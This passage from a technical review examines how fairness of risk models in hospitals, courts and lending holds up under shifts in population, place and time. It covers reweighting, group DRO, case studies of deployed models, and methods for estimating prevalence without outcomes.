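λ = (1−γ) · π′ + γ · π, where γ = C₂(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / (C₁ + C₂(1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

This is partial, or "shrinkage", reweighting. C₁ measures how strongly the groups favour different models. If one model is best for both, C₁ is zero, γ is 1 and the hospital should leave the proportions unchanged. As the amount of data grows without limit, γ goes to zero and the hospital should reweight fully.

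The idea comes from Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, who worked out the best weight for a linear regression. In their example the groups differ only by a constant Δ in the outcome. C₁ is then Δ², and C₂ is the variance of the noise times one more than the number of features. With ten features, a noise variance of 1, and a minority that makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target, the best λ is roughly:

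| Training records | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1 | 35% | 46% | 49.5% |
| Δ = 0.5 | 22% | 37% | 48% |

A hospital won't know C₁ and C₂, so Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying values of γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out records weighted to match the target mix.

### Is the gain from fairness an artefact?

In simulated data with 2,000 records and the same shift from 10% to 50%, Asiaee and Aryan found the lowest loss at a λ of about 30%. The average loss was 0.542, compared with 0.551 for no correction and 0.556 for full correction. Full reweighting was thus worse than none, though these differences are small next to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.04. On real data with the same shift, partial reweighting gave the highest accuracy in the target by a small margin:

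| | No correction | Full reweighting | Partial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

Adding a demographic parity penalty to the partly reweighted Adult model nearly eliminated the gap in flagging rates, but reduced accuracy by 4.6 points, to 78.5%. Asiaee and Aryan describe this as the true loss of accuracy from demographic parity on these data.

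They demonstrate the artefact in only one experiment, with 1,000 Adult records of which 5% came from women. Accuracy was 76.2% with the fairness penalty, 74.8% with the uncorrected model and 77.5% with partial reweighting. The uncorrected figure is oddly low, because the uncorrected model reached 82.3% in another of their experiments, also with 1,000 Adult records but with women at only 1%. Nothing in the described set-up explains why a less skewed sample should do so much worse. When women made up 30% of the Adult records, the penalty gave lower accuracy than even the uncorrected model. The algebra shows that the artefact can happen, but there is little evidence so far that it is common.

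Asiaee and Aryan's experiments also don't refute Maity and colleagues' COMPAS result for equalized odds, because they tested demographic parity instead. Neither paper compares an equalized odds constraint with a reweighted model on the same target, so it is unclear how much of the 1.8-point gain reweighting alone would have achieved.

### When outcomes are missing or wrong

Reweighting the groups assumes that the records within each group are accurate, but they may not be. For instance, if low-income patients often return to a different hospital, the first hospital has no record of those returns. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that training with an equal opportunity constraint can still produce the best model in some such cases.

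Suppose the best model flags 3,000 better-off patients and 1,000 low-income patients, and 75% of the flagged patients in each group return. Suppose also that the hospital has lost the records of 80% of the low-income patients who returned. Of the 1,000 low-income patients the best model flags, the data now include 150 who returned and 250 who did not, so a model trained in the ordinary way flags no low-income patients.

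The missing records don't change the best model's true positive rate, because the hospital lost them at random. Under the constraint, a model that flags no returning low-income patients can't flag any returning better-off patients either. That would avoid 100 apparent errors in the small group and add 1,500 in the large one (2,250 missed returns minus 750 false alarms), so constrained training keeps the best model. In general, this works if

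(1−r)(1−2η) + r((1−η)β − η) > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's true share of the population, η is the best model's error rate, and β is the share of that group's positive cases that remain in the data. Here r = 0.25, η = 0.25 and β = 0.2, and the left side is 0.35.

Blum and Stangl compare several remedies for a group's positive cases that are missing, recorded as negative, or both. In the last column, negative cases may be missing as well. "Yes" means that the remedy finds the best model under suitable conditions:

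| | Missing | Recorded as negative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| More weight on the group's positives | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when outcomes are recorded wrongly, because a patient who returned but has no recorded return counts as a false positive when the model flags them. Reweighting fails when wrong outcomes and missing patients cancel out in the recorded return rate. Suppose a quarter of a group returns. If the hospital records half of those patients as not returning and loses the records of two thirds of the patients who did not return, a quarter of the remaining records still show a return, so there seems to be nothing to correct. Demographic parity fails when a group's positive cases are missing, because even a model that makes no errors flags a smaller share of that group.

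These results assume that the best model flags the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, which makes true prevalence equal. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption with the example of offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption fails in a hospital where true prevalence is 20% in one group and 10% in the other. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data, but still requires the best available model to be fair and to meet a robustness condition.

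### Training for the worst-off group

If the hospital can't forecast its future mix of groups, it can minimize the largest group loss instead of an average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) popularized this method, called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). The average loss over any mix of groups can't exceed the loss in the worst group, so the method minimizes the worst case over all mixes. Unlike risk parity, group DRO doesn't require the majority's error to rise to 30% when the minority's can't fall below 30%.

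Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often does little for a large neural network that fits its training data perfectly, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. Group DRO needs strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting every record. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with or without group DRO under standard settings. With strong regularization, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 37.8% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5%.

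Results on hospital records are much less encouraging. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested group DRO, balanced sampling and separate models for each group on the records of 212,140 hospital patients and on two intensive-care datasets. It compared groups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, none of these methods outperformed ordinary training on all the data, and the study found no improvement for 30-day readmission.

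The way group DRO picks the worst group may be part of the reason. In the models predicting death in hospital, groups with higher death rates generally had a higher loss. Only 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89, so the "worst" group may simply be the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict. When Pfohl and colleagues applied group DRO to age groups, predictions got worse, particularly for younger patients.

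### Tabular foundation models

Researchers have recently applied worst-group training to tabular foundation models. Developers pretrain such a model on many tables, and users then give it records with known outcomes as context instead of training a new model. When it makes a prediction, the model gives some of these records more weight, or "attention", than others. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated data in which two groups each made up 5% of the records. For people in these groups, TabPFN, a leading model, typically gave only 23% of its attention to records from their own group.

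Their method, DR-TFM, retrains 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters to reduce the loss in the worst group, which raised that figure to 56%. It doesn't need to know anyone's group, because it clusters similar records that have the same outcome and treats the clusters as groups. Here is the accuracy in the worst group on real data:

| | TabPFN | With DR-TFM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks | 47.9% | 72.6% |
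| Income, trained and tested in the same state (average of three) | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| Massachusetts only | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Income, tested in a different state (average of three) | 64.2% | 68.3% |

The method produced large gains on the benchmarks, and it also raised worst-group accuracy on them by 15 to 22 points for four other foundation models. But the groups in these tests combine an attribute with the outcome, such as women with high incomes, so a group's accuracy is either a true positive rate or one minus a false positive rate. An ordinary model of a rare outcome flags few people and has a low true positive rate for both sexes. Flagging more women and more men would raise worst-group accuracy without narrowing the gap between the sexes. If the method does this by raising everyone's scores, it also damages calibration, so a hospital that uses the scores as probabilities should recheck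 calibration after applying the method.

Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) instead favour context records from which a person's group is hard to predict. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, they report better demographic parity and equalized odds with little loss of accuracy.

### Which method to choose

Partial reweighting is the best starting point for a hospital that can forecast its future patient mix and trusts its recorded outcomes. It takes little compute, and the search over γ tends to leave the proportions unchanged if the groups don't need different models. But because it optimizes average accuracy, it can still leave one group with far more errors than another.

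Group DRO suits a hospital that has no useful forecast or cares most about the worst-served group. In the worked example, Group DRO would select the model with an 18% error in both groups. The hospital would lose 1.5 points of accuracy at a 50/50 mix, but its error would not exceed 18% at any mix.

A fairness constraint makes sense if the hospital wants equal error rates for their own sake and accepts some loss of accuracy. It may also improve accuracy if one group's positive cases are missing or wrongly recorded, but the hospital needs a reason to believe that true prevalence is similar across groups. In that case, equal opportunity is the safest constraint.

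None of these methods is reliable enough to adopt without testing. *FairSelect* (2026), an evaluation on clinical data, found that the effect of a fairness method depends on the data, the type of model and the source of the bias. The hospital can compare each method with ordinary training, using held-out patients weighted to match the expected mix, and check the errors in each group as well as the average error.

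If no method beats ordinary training, Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data or less noisy data. Extra records help only if their outcomes are recorded correctly. Ceccon and colleagues recorded a fifth of a group's positive cases as negative. In six of the eight settings, the gap in true positive rates was slightly smaller when they left the group out of the training data than when they kept it in, although most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

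## What happened to fairness in new places and later years?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the shift by resampling or deleting records. The census comparisons between states were an exception, but they involved income, and no hospital or court was using the models. A few studies have followed medical and criminal justice predictions into later years or other places and measured what happened to the gaps between groups.

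### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The models followed the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons use, and they did not use race. The researchers then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with White patients.

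At the start, the gaps between the sexes were large and those between races were small. Here they are in percentage points, on 2013 patients held out from training:

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, women minus men | +8.6 | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| FPR, women minus men | −12.5 | −11.4 | −9.3 |
| TPR, Black minus White | +5.4 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| FPR, Black minus White | −2.0 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

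None of the racial gaps in true positive rates was distinguishable from zero, and neither was the gap between the sexes for death.

Over the next ten years, the false positive gap between women and men widened in all three models. The gap between Black and White patients also widened in the pneumonia model, where false positives rose in both groups but faster among Black patients. Black patients had started with slightly fewer false positives than White patients, so the gap seems to have reversed as well as grown. In the readmission model, the gaps between races stayed stable because performance worsened at a similar pace for both groups.

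The share of women among the patients rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. Neither this increase nor a shift in prevalence within groups can explain the wider gaps, because neither changes any group's false positive rate.

The readmission model's results are also some evidence against covariate shift. Its true and false positive rates both rose, so patients were more likely to score above the threshold whether or not they returned. Yet the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. More patients had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure or kidney failure than in 2013, which would raise their scores. If patients with the same chart had still had the same risk, readmissions should have gone up. Care may have improved, or staff may have recorded more diagnoses for patients who were no sicker, and either would be a concept shift.

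### Updating the model for everyone at once

Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model with automatic updates. Software tracked how well the scores matched real rates across all patients and raised an alert when the match got worse. A test then identified the mildest correction that helped. The corrections ranged from adding a constant to everyone's log-odds to reshaping the whole calibration curve. Over the ten years, the software corrected the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

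These updates had mixed effects on the gaps between women and men:

| | False positive gap without updates | False positive gap with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | Returned to about its 2013 size |
| Death | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |

For pneumonia, updating also did not close the new gap between Black and White patients. The updated readmission model had a lower true positive rate than it had in 2013, so it missed a larger share of the patients who returned.

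In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a wider gap in later years than if it had not been updated. It would be odd to count the narrower gap as a success, since it came from worse predictions for men. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting the change in each group's own rate next to the change in the gap.

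Davis and colleagues think updating favoured men because men had about ten times as many operations as women. Suppose the scores are 4 points too high for men and right for women. If 91% of patients are men, the average score is 3.6 points too high. Subtracting 3.6 points from everyone's score nearly fixes the scores for men but makes women's scores 3.6 points too low.

The study is exploratory. It tests many trends without a full correction for chance, although it uses a stricter threshold than usual (P < 0.01). The quarterly data for women are also sparse. Women had about 3,700 operations per quarter, and fewer than 90 of those would have led to pneumonia, so a quarterly true positive rate has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points. This may be why the clear trends are in false positive rates, which are calculated from thousands of patients. The true positive rate matters more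 to a hospital that phones people who need help, but ten years of national data give a less precise estimate of it.

### Skin photographs from other countries

A move to a new place can change a gap much faster. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on 12,024 cases from an American service that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. The model chooses among 26 common conditions and "other", and a case counts as correct if the right answer is among its top three. They then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia and 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand:

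| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30 to 44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45 to 64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65 to 89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap | 1.1 points | 12.9 points | 21.3 points |

Judged on the American figures alone, the model looked fair across ages. The gap between women and men stayed small, at about 1 point in the United States and Colombia and 2 points in Australia and New Zealand. A hospital that checks fairness for one attribute in a new place therefore can't assume the same result for others.

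Schrouff and colleagues made the training data more varied by adding the Australian and New Zealand cases. Overall accuracy in Colombia then came closer to accuracy on the source data, but the gap between age groups in how often the model's first choice was right barely changed, from about 11.5 points to 11.4.

### How to find out which parts of the data changed

Schrouff and colleagues wanted to know why fairness had failed to carry over. Their method is meant to identify which variables the place affects directly. It requires some labelled cases from the new place and a causal diagram like Singh and colleagues', in which a variable C represents the place.

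1. Draw the diagram. For skin conditions, age and sex influence which condition a person has, and all three influence what the photograph looks like.
2. Compare the variables that have no causes in the diagram, here age and sex, directly between the two places.
3. For each of the other variables, train a classifier to tell the two places apart using only that variable's causes. Use its output to weight the cases so that the causes are distributed alike in both places.
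4. Compare the weighted averages of the variable with a t-test. Repeat this on 100 random resamples of the data, and combine the results.
5. Draw an arrow from C to every variable that still differs.

The weights in step 3 separate direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose psoriasis affects 10% of younger patients and 5% of older ones in both countries, but older patients make up 20% of cases in one country and 40% in the other. The overall rates are then 9% and 8%, so an unweighted comparison would suggest that the disease differs between the countries. If both age groups get equal weight, the rate is 7.5% in each country. The method therefore draws an arrow from C to age but none from C to the condition.

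A photograph has far too many pixels to test one by one, so Schrouff and colleagues ran the photographs through a model trained to recognize the conditions and compared its outputs. This can miss differences that don't affect those outputs.

The researchers tested the method on shifts they had created. When they compared American data with other American data, it falsely detected a difference in 2% to 8.5% of tests, close to the intended 5%. They then removed young acne patients, which raised the average age of the acne cases by about ten years. The method correctly detected changes in age and in the conditions, and none in the photographs.

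In the Colombian data, it found that patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40, and that three of the 27 conditions had different rates among people of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed among people with the same condition, age and sex. For instance, American cases of one common growth in older women had a median of three photographs, while Colombian cases had five. The differences were larger in Australia and New Zealand, where the median age was 58 and 25 of the 27 conditions had different rates.

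Schrouff and colleagues call a shift "compound" if C has arrows to several variables. Their names for the single arrows can mislead readers of the theory. They call an arrow from C to the photographs "covariate shift", but in this diagram the arrow means that P(X ∣ Y, A) changes, whereas within-group prevalence shift holds P(X ∣ Y, A) fixed.

The method is better at finding changes than at ruling them out, because it can miss a real difference in a small sample and the t-test compares only averages. The result also depends on the diagram, and nobody can test for a change in something the records leave out, such as patients' living conditions.

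### A correction that made the gap worse

The second application used records from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients from general units to predict who would stay longer than three days, and tested it on 10,442 patients from cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but this figure alone would not have revealed that the pattern across ages had changed. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was 5 points below that of the best-served age group in the general units, but only 1 point below in the cardiac units.

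They then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The results, in percentage points, are a warning for anyone who treats fairness on source data as a safeguard:

| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap before the correction | 7 | 7 |
| Accuracy gap after | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Equalized odds gap after | Almost 0 | 16 |

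Before the correction, the equalized odds gap in the cardiac units had been about 5 points. The correction fitted each age group's errors in the general units, which differed from those in the cardiac units.

The diagnostic method found that cardiac patients differed in age and sex, in earlier illnesses among people of the same age and sex, and in treatments among people with the same illnesses. It detected no change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in the chance of a long stay, after balancing age, sex, illnesses and treatments. This is only weak evidence that there was no change. A classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87% accuracy from those variables, so few patients in one kind of unit had close matches in the other. Schrouff and colleagues note that the test may have had too little statistical power.

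### Arrest predictions for people born a decade later

Courts face a similar problem when they use old data to judge young defendants. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used data from a study of 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s.

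One model used six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another used 35 features. Both were well calibrated for the older cohort. For the younger cohort, the six-factor model overpredicted arrest by 89% and the 35-feature model by 56%, and a random forest did no better.

Arrests had fallen by almost half between the two cohorts. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same people, counted 1.16 arrests per person between ages 17 and 24 in the older cohort and 0.61 in the younger. Poverty, self-control and other childhood circumstances did not explain the difference. Montana and colleagues cite further work that attributes the drop in roughly equal parts to changes in behaviour and in policing.

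Including arrests at age 17 or 18 helped the models only a little. They still overpredicted arrests from ages 19 to 24 by about 67% and 35%. The ranking of people changed too. Of the younger people whom the old models placed in the riskiest quarter, models trained on their own cohort placed only 53% there on average. The change would therefore also affect a court that uses scores only to rank defendants.

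Montana and colleagues call this error cohort bias and argue that it is distinct from racial bias, because it appears within every racial group. Their calibration lines imply the following arrest rates among people with a predicted risk of 40%:

| | White and other | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cohort, six-factor model | 40% | 38% | 40% |
| Younger cohort, six-factor model | 18% | 24% | 20% |
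| Younger cohort, 35-feature model | 22% | 28% | 25% |

An audit that compared only racial groups would have found a 6-point gap in the younger cohort but missed an error of 16 to 22 points that affected everyone in that cohort. The model was unfair to people born later. A judge using it could have refused bail to a defendant born in 1995 because of a score that was accurate for someone born in 1985.

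Neil and colleagues found no clear evidence that the change between cohorts differed by race or gender (the interactions were not significant). This supports the view that cohort bias is a separate problem. But with about a thousand people, such a test can easily miss a moderate difference. The 6-point gap in the table is also uncertain, because the racial groups contain only 242 to 424 people each across both cohorts. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the drift was equally large for everyone.

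The coefficients of individual features changed between the cohorts along with the average risk, which is a concept shift. Updating the average risk would therefore not have been enough, though it would be after a within-group prevalence shift. Having a first-generation immigrant as caregiver was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older cohort (a coefficient of −0.50) and a higher chance in the younger one (+0.45). Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor, with its coefficient rising from 0.16 to 0.68. Which coefficients change depends on the features in the model, but Montana and colleagues found the relationships unstable overall.

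The sample represents young people in Chicago, not defendants, and courts don't use these models. Still, the gap of 6 to 17 years between the cohorts is realistic. Until 2020, New York City used a pretrial tool that was developed in 2003 and had not been updated.

### Prisons, children's wards and loans

US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to estimate the risk of reoffending, and the Department of Justice regularly tests it on people released more recently. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives an AUC of 0.75 to 0.79 across samples for version 1.3. The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) is the fourth report in the series. According to the department, earlier rounds found that PATTERN predicted reoffending strongly in all five racial and ethnic groups, but also that predictions differed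 by race and ethnicity. Predictions can differ in this way even when the AUC is good in every group, because each group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks people within that group. If the model doubled the predicted risk of everyone in one group, that group's AUC would stay the same.

Small samples usually limit what hospital studies can show about fairness. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns staff when children in intensive care are about to deteriorate. The model caught 83% of deteriorations among White patients and 57% among Black patients. The paper reports that the model "exhibited fairness" because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). But the confidence interval for Black patients runs from 33% to 81%, which suggests only about 16 events. With so little data, the 26-point gap may be chance, or the model may miss a much larger share of deteriorations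 among Black children, so the test result is not evidence that the model is fair.

Other medical studies check subgroups only in data from the original source. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, used held-out patients from the source data for its audit. It found calibration errors of 2 to 3 points in two racial categories and recommended correcting them before deployment, but those corrections might not suit another hospital. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* says that many medical imaging datasets contain little demographic information and that developers usually report a single overall score.

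Lenders have a different problem, because they learn who repays only among the people they lend to. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses American mortgage records with this limitation, which is standard in credit research and can badly distort a fairness measure. Suppose 100 applicants in a group would default and a model flags 60 of them, a true positive rate of 60%. If loan officers have already turned away 40 of the flagged applicants and 10 of the others, the records contain only 50 defaults. The model flags 20 of those, so the measured rate is 40%. If officers become stricter with one group, the measured gap between groups can change even though the model and the applicants stay the same.

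Researchers therefore often simulate what happens to borrowers over time. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) starts from real credit scores, then raises a borrower's score by one step after a repayment and lowers it after a default. Such simulations can show how a gap might develop, but not how gaps did develop among a lender's real applicants.

### When a gap does not mean the model is unfair

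These studies measure gaps between groups, which can appear even when the model isn't flawed. Pfohl and colleagues' 2025 paper on subgroup evaluations shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups when the groups have different risks.

Suppose each patient has a risk of either 40% or 10%, the model knows exactly which, and the hospital phones everyone above 20%. Each group has 1,000 patients:

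| | Low-income | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a risk of 40% | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a risk of 10% | 500 | 800 |
| TPR | 80% | 50% |
| FPR | 40% | 14% |
| Share of flagged patients who return | 40% | 40% |

The true positive rates differ by 30 points, although the hospital treats patients with the same risk alike. More of the better-off patients who return had a low risk, and no model could have picked them out from the same records. To close the gap, the hospital would have to phone some better-off patients with a 10% risk, or stop phoning some low-income patients with a 40% risk.

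Pfohl and colleagues propose to ask how the model would perform on the whole population if it had the same mix of patients as the group. They choose a control variable V, which can be the features, the outcome or the score. For group a, each person in the population gets a weight proportional to P(A=a ∣ V), and the adjusted gap is

T = (performance in group a) − (weighted performance in the whole population)

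In the example, 200 of the 700 high-risk patients are better-off, so each high-risk patient gets a weight of 0.29. Each low-risk patient gets 0.62, because 800 of the 1,300 are better-off. The weighted population then has 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk patients, and its true positive rate is 50%. T is zero, so the different mix of risks explains the whole gap.

Now suppose the model overlooks half of the high-risk patients in the better-off group. The group's true positive rate falls to 25%. The weighted population's rate is 43%, so T is −18 points, and the mix of patients does not explain the gap. (The population includes the group itself, which makes T smaller. Compared with low-income patients alone, the difference would be 25 points.)

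The interpretation of a performance gap between groups depends on the choice of control variable V. Controlling for features explains the gap if group membership adds no information about risk once the features are known. Controlling for the outcome explains it if the features of people with the same outcome are distributed alike in every group and the model does not use group membership. Controlling for the score tests whether people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in each group. In US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that features explained racial differences in performance fairly well for a model predicting income, but generally not for one predicting public health insurance coverage.

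A model can be unfair even when T is zero. If the model ignores a disease that is more common in one group, it may perform equally badly for everyone with that disease. Controlling for features then removes the gap between groups that would have revealed the problem. The method also assumes that the data represent the population and record outcomes correctly. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting adjusted gaps alongside unadjusted ones.

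Some of the gaps among the veterans look like the one in the table. Women had lower readmission rates than men, as well as lower true and false positive rates. Davis and colleagues detected no difference in calibration between the sexes, which is consistent with fewer women being at high risk. They did not adjust for the mix of patients, so it may also explain some of the later widening.

That explanation is less convincing for the skin model. Older people have different conditions, and some conditions are harder to recognize, but the gaps between age groups also changed within a single condition. For the growth that had more photographs per case in Colombia, the largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 4 points in the American data. In Australia and New Zealand it was 32 points, and accuracy rose with age. The samples for single conditions are small, but a new mix of conditions could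 not produce this change.

### How many of these shifts fit the theory?

Five of the shifts come with enough detail to compare them with the assumptions of the theorems:

| | Only group shares changed | Only prevalence within groups changed | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, 2013 to 2023 | No | No | Doubtful |
| Skin, US to Colombia | No | No | Unlikely |
| Skin, US to Australia and New Zealand | No | No | Unlikely |
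| General to cardiac intensive care | No | No | Not ruled out |
| Chicago, 1980s to 1990s births | No | No | No |

None of the five shifts was purely demographic, so Shifty's and STABLE's guarantees for changing group shares would not have covered any of them. None was purely a change in prevalence within groups either. In intensive care, the corrected model's equalized odds gap rose to 16 points, whereas either kind of shift alone would have left it near zero.

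Covariate shift is harder to judge. It requires P(Y ∣ X, A) to stay fixed but allows ages, illnesses and treatments to change together, so a shift that Schrouff and colleagues call compound can still be a covariate shift. The intensive care data are compatible with covariate shift, but the test was weak. In the skin photographs, both the rates of the conditions and their appearance changed, so P(Y ∣ X, A) could have stayed fixed only if the two changes happened to cancel out.

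Five shifts are too few to estimate how often the assumptions hold, and the selection is biased. Schrouff and colleagues chose applications in which fairness had failed to carry over, and a hospital where nothing changed would have had little reason to publish. But the five include a change of country, a change of ward and the passage of ten years, all of which are ordinary for a risk model.

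## Can lost fairness be detected and repaired without outcomes?

Researchers could measure unfairness in the studies of veterans and of young people in Chicago because they had the outcomes. An institution that has just started using a model on new people has to wait for the outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Until then, staff have only features, scores, flags and perhaps each person's group.

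### Estimating the new prevalence from the flags

If only prevalence within groups has changed, each group keeps its old true and false positive rates. Solving the formula for the flagging rate then gives the new prevalence:

π = (flagging rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For a group with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, a flagging rate of 32% implies a prevalence of (0.32 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 20%.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that the model's overall error rate in the target is then "identifiable", meaning that source outcomes and unlabelled target records are enough to determine it:

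error rate = Σ (share of group a) × [πₐ(1 − TPRₐ) + (1 − πₐ) · FPRₐ]

Suppose the hospital in the running example flags 32% of low-income patients in 2026 and still flags 24% of the others. With its old true and false positive rates of 60% and 20%, the formula gives a prevalence of 30% among low-income patients and 10% among the others. With low-income patients making up 80% of the total, the error rate has risen from 23% to 25.2%. The predictive parity gap has grown from 18 points to 31, because 56% of flagged low-income patients will return, while the figure for other flagged patients is still 25%. If the assumption holds, staff can calculate all this before any outcomes are known.

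The estimate is less precise than it looks because the formula divides every sampling error by TPR − FPR, which enlarges it. In the 80/20 example, with 1,000 people from each year and an old prevalence of 10%, the estimated new prevalence is 20%, give or take 6.5 points. If TPR − FPR were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the margin would be about three times as wide.

### TAP-GPPS

Asiaee and Aryan build these estimates into TAP-GPPS, a procedure that restores demographic parity by giving each group a new threshold:

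1. Train a calibrated model on the source data and record each group's prevalence there.
2. Estimate each group's new prevalence from the target records. The hospital can use the formula above, or an iterative method (EM) that corrects the scores for a guessed prevalence, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles.
3. Correct the scores in each group by Bayes' rule.
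4. For each of many possible flagging rates, find the threshold in each group that flags that share of its members.
5. Choose the flagging rate with the lowest estimated error, among those that keep the gap within the limit.

The correction in step 3 doesn't change the order of patients within a group, so at any given flagging rate the hospital phones the same people with or without it. It can only influence the choice of rate in step 5. The results on synthetic data reflect this. Prevalence in the two groups went from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, and the figures are averages over ten runs, with gaps in percentage points:

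| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
| New thresholds, uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| TAP-GPPS (EM) | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.9 |

The small advantage over uncorrected scores is well within the variation between runs. The new thresholds also made the equalized odds gap (here the sum of the gaps in TPR and FPR) about five times larger, although the shift itself had not affected it. TAP-GPPS therefore makes sense for a hospital only if its goal is demographic parity.

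Under a moderate shift in the Adult income data, TAP-GPPS reduced the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. Asiaee and Aryan created that shift by resampling, so the assumption held by design. They also describe splits of COMPAS and a health spending survey, but report TAP-GPPS results only for the synthetic and Adult data.

An accompanying theorem limits the error in the estimated demographic parity gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

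Σ (C₁ / (κ√mₐ) + C₂ / √nₐ) × √log(number of groups / δ)

where mₐ is the number of target records in group a, nₐ is the number of source records, and κ is the smallest TPR − FPR in any group. The paper gives no values for C₁ and C₂, so a hospital can't calculate the limit, but the formula shows that halving it takes four times as much data. In the synthetic tests, about 500 target records per group brought the remaining gap below 5 points. For demographic parity the theorem is more complicated than it needs to be. If staff put the estimated prevalence back into the formula for the flagging rate, they get the flagging rate they started with, which they could simply have counted.

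### The same records can fit different shifts

The earlier group of 300 people, whose prevalence rose from 20% to 30% in three ways, shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Staff could estimate prevalence from the flags, which assumes a prevalence shift, or from the average score, which assumes a covariate shift:

| | Flagging rate | Estimate from flags | Estimate from average score | Real prevalence |
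|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cases, same profiles | 38% | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| More high-risk people | 67% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Extra cases at random | 33% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Each method works for its own kind of shift, and neither works in the last row. An estimate of 100% is obviously wrong, but the error in the top row is harder to notice. A flagging rate of 38% is consistent with a prevalence of 30% and a TPR of 67%, or with a prevalence of 21% and a TPR of 71%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes the general point that the same source data and unlabelled target data can imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under a prevalence shift. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy can be right in both cases.

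A score with many levels allows a partial check. Under a within-group prevalence shift, every threshold should give the same prevalence estimate, so the assumption fails if a threshold of 0.2 gives 30% and a threshold of 0.5 gives 45%. Agreement between thresholds is much weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because when extra cases arise at random, the scores don't change and every threshold still gives the old prevalence.

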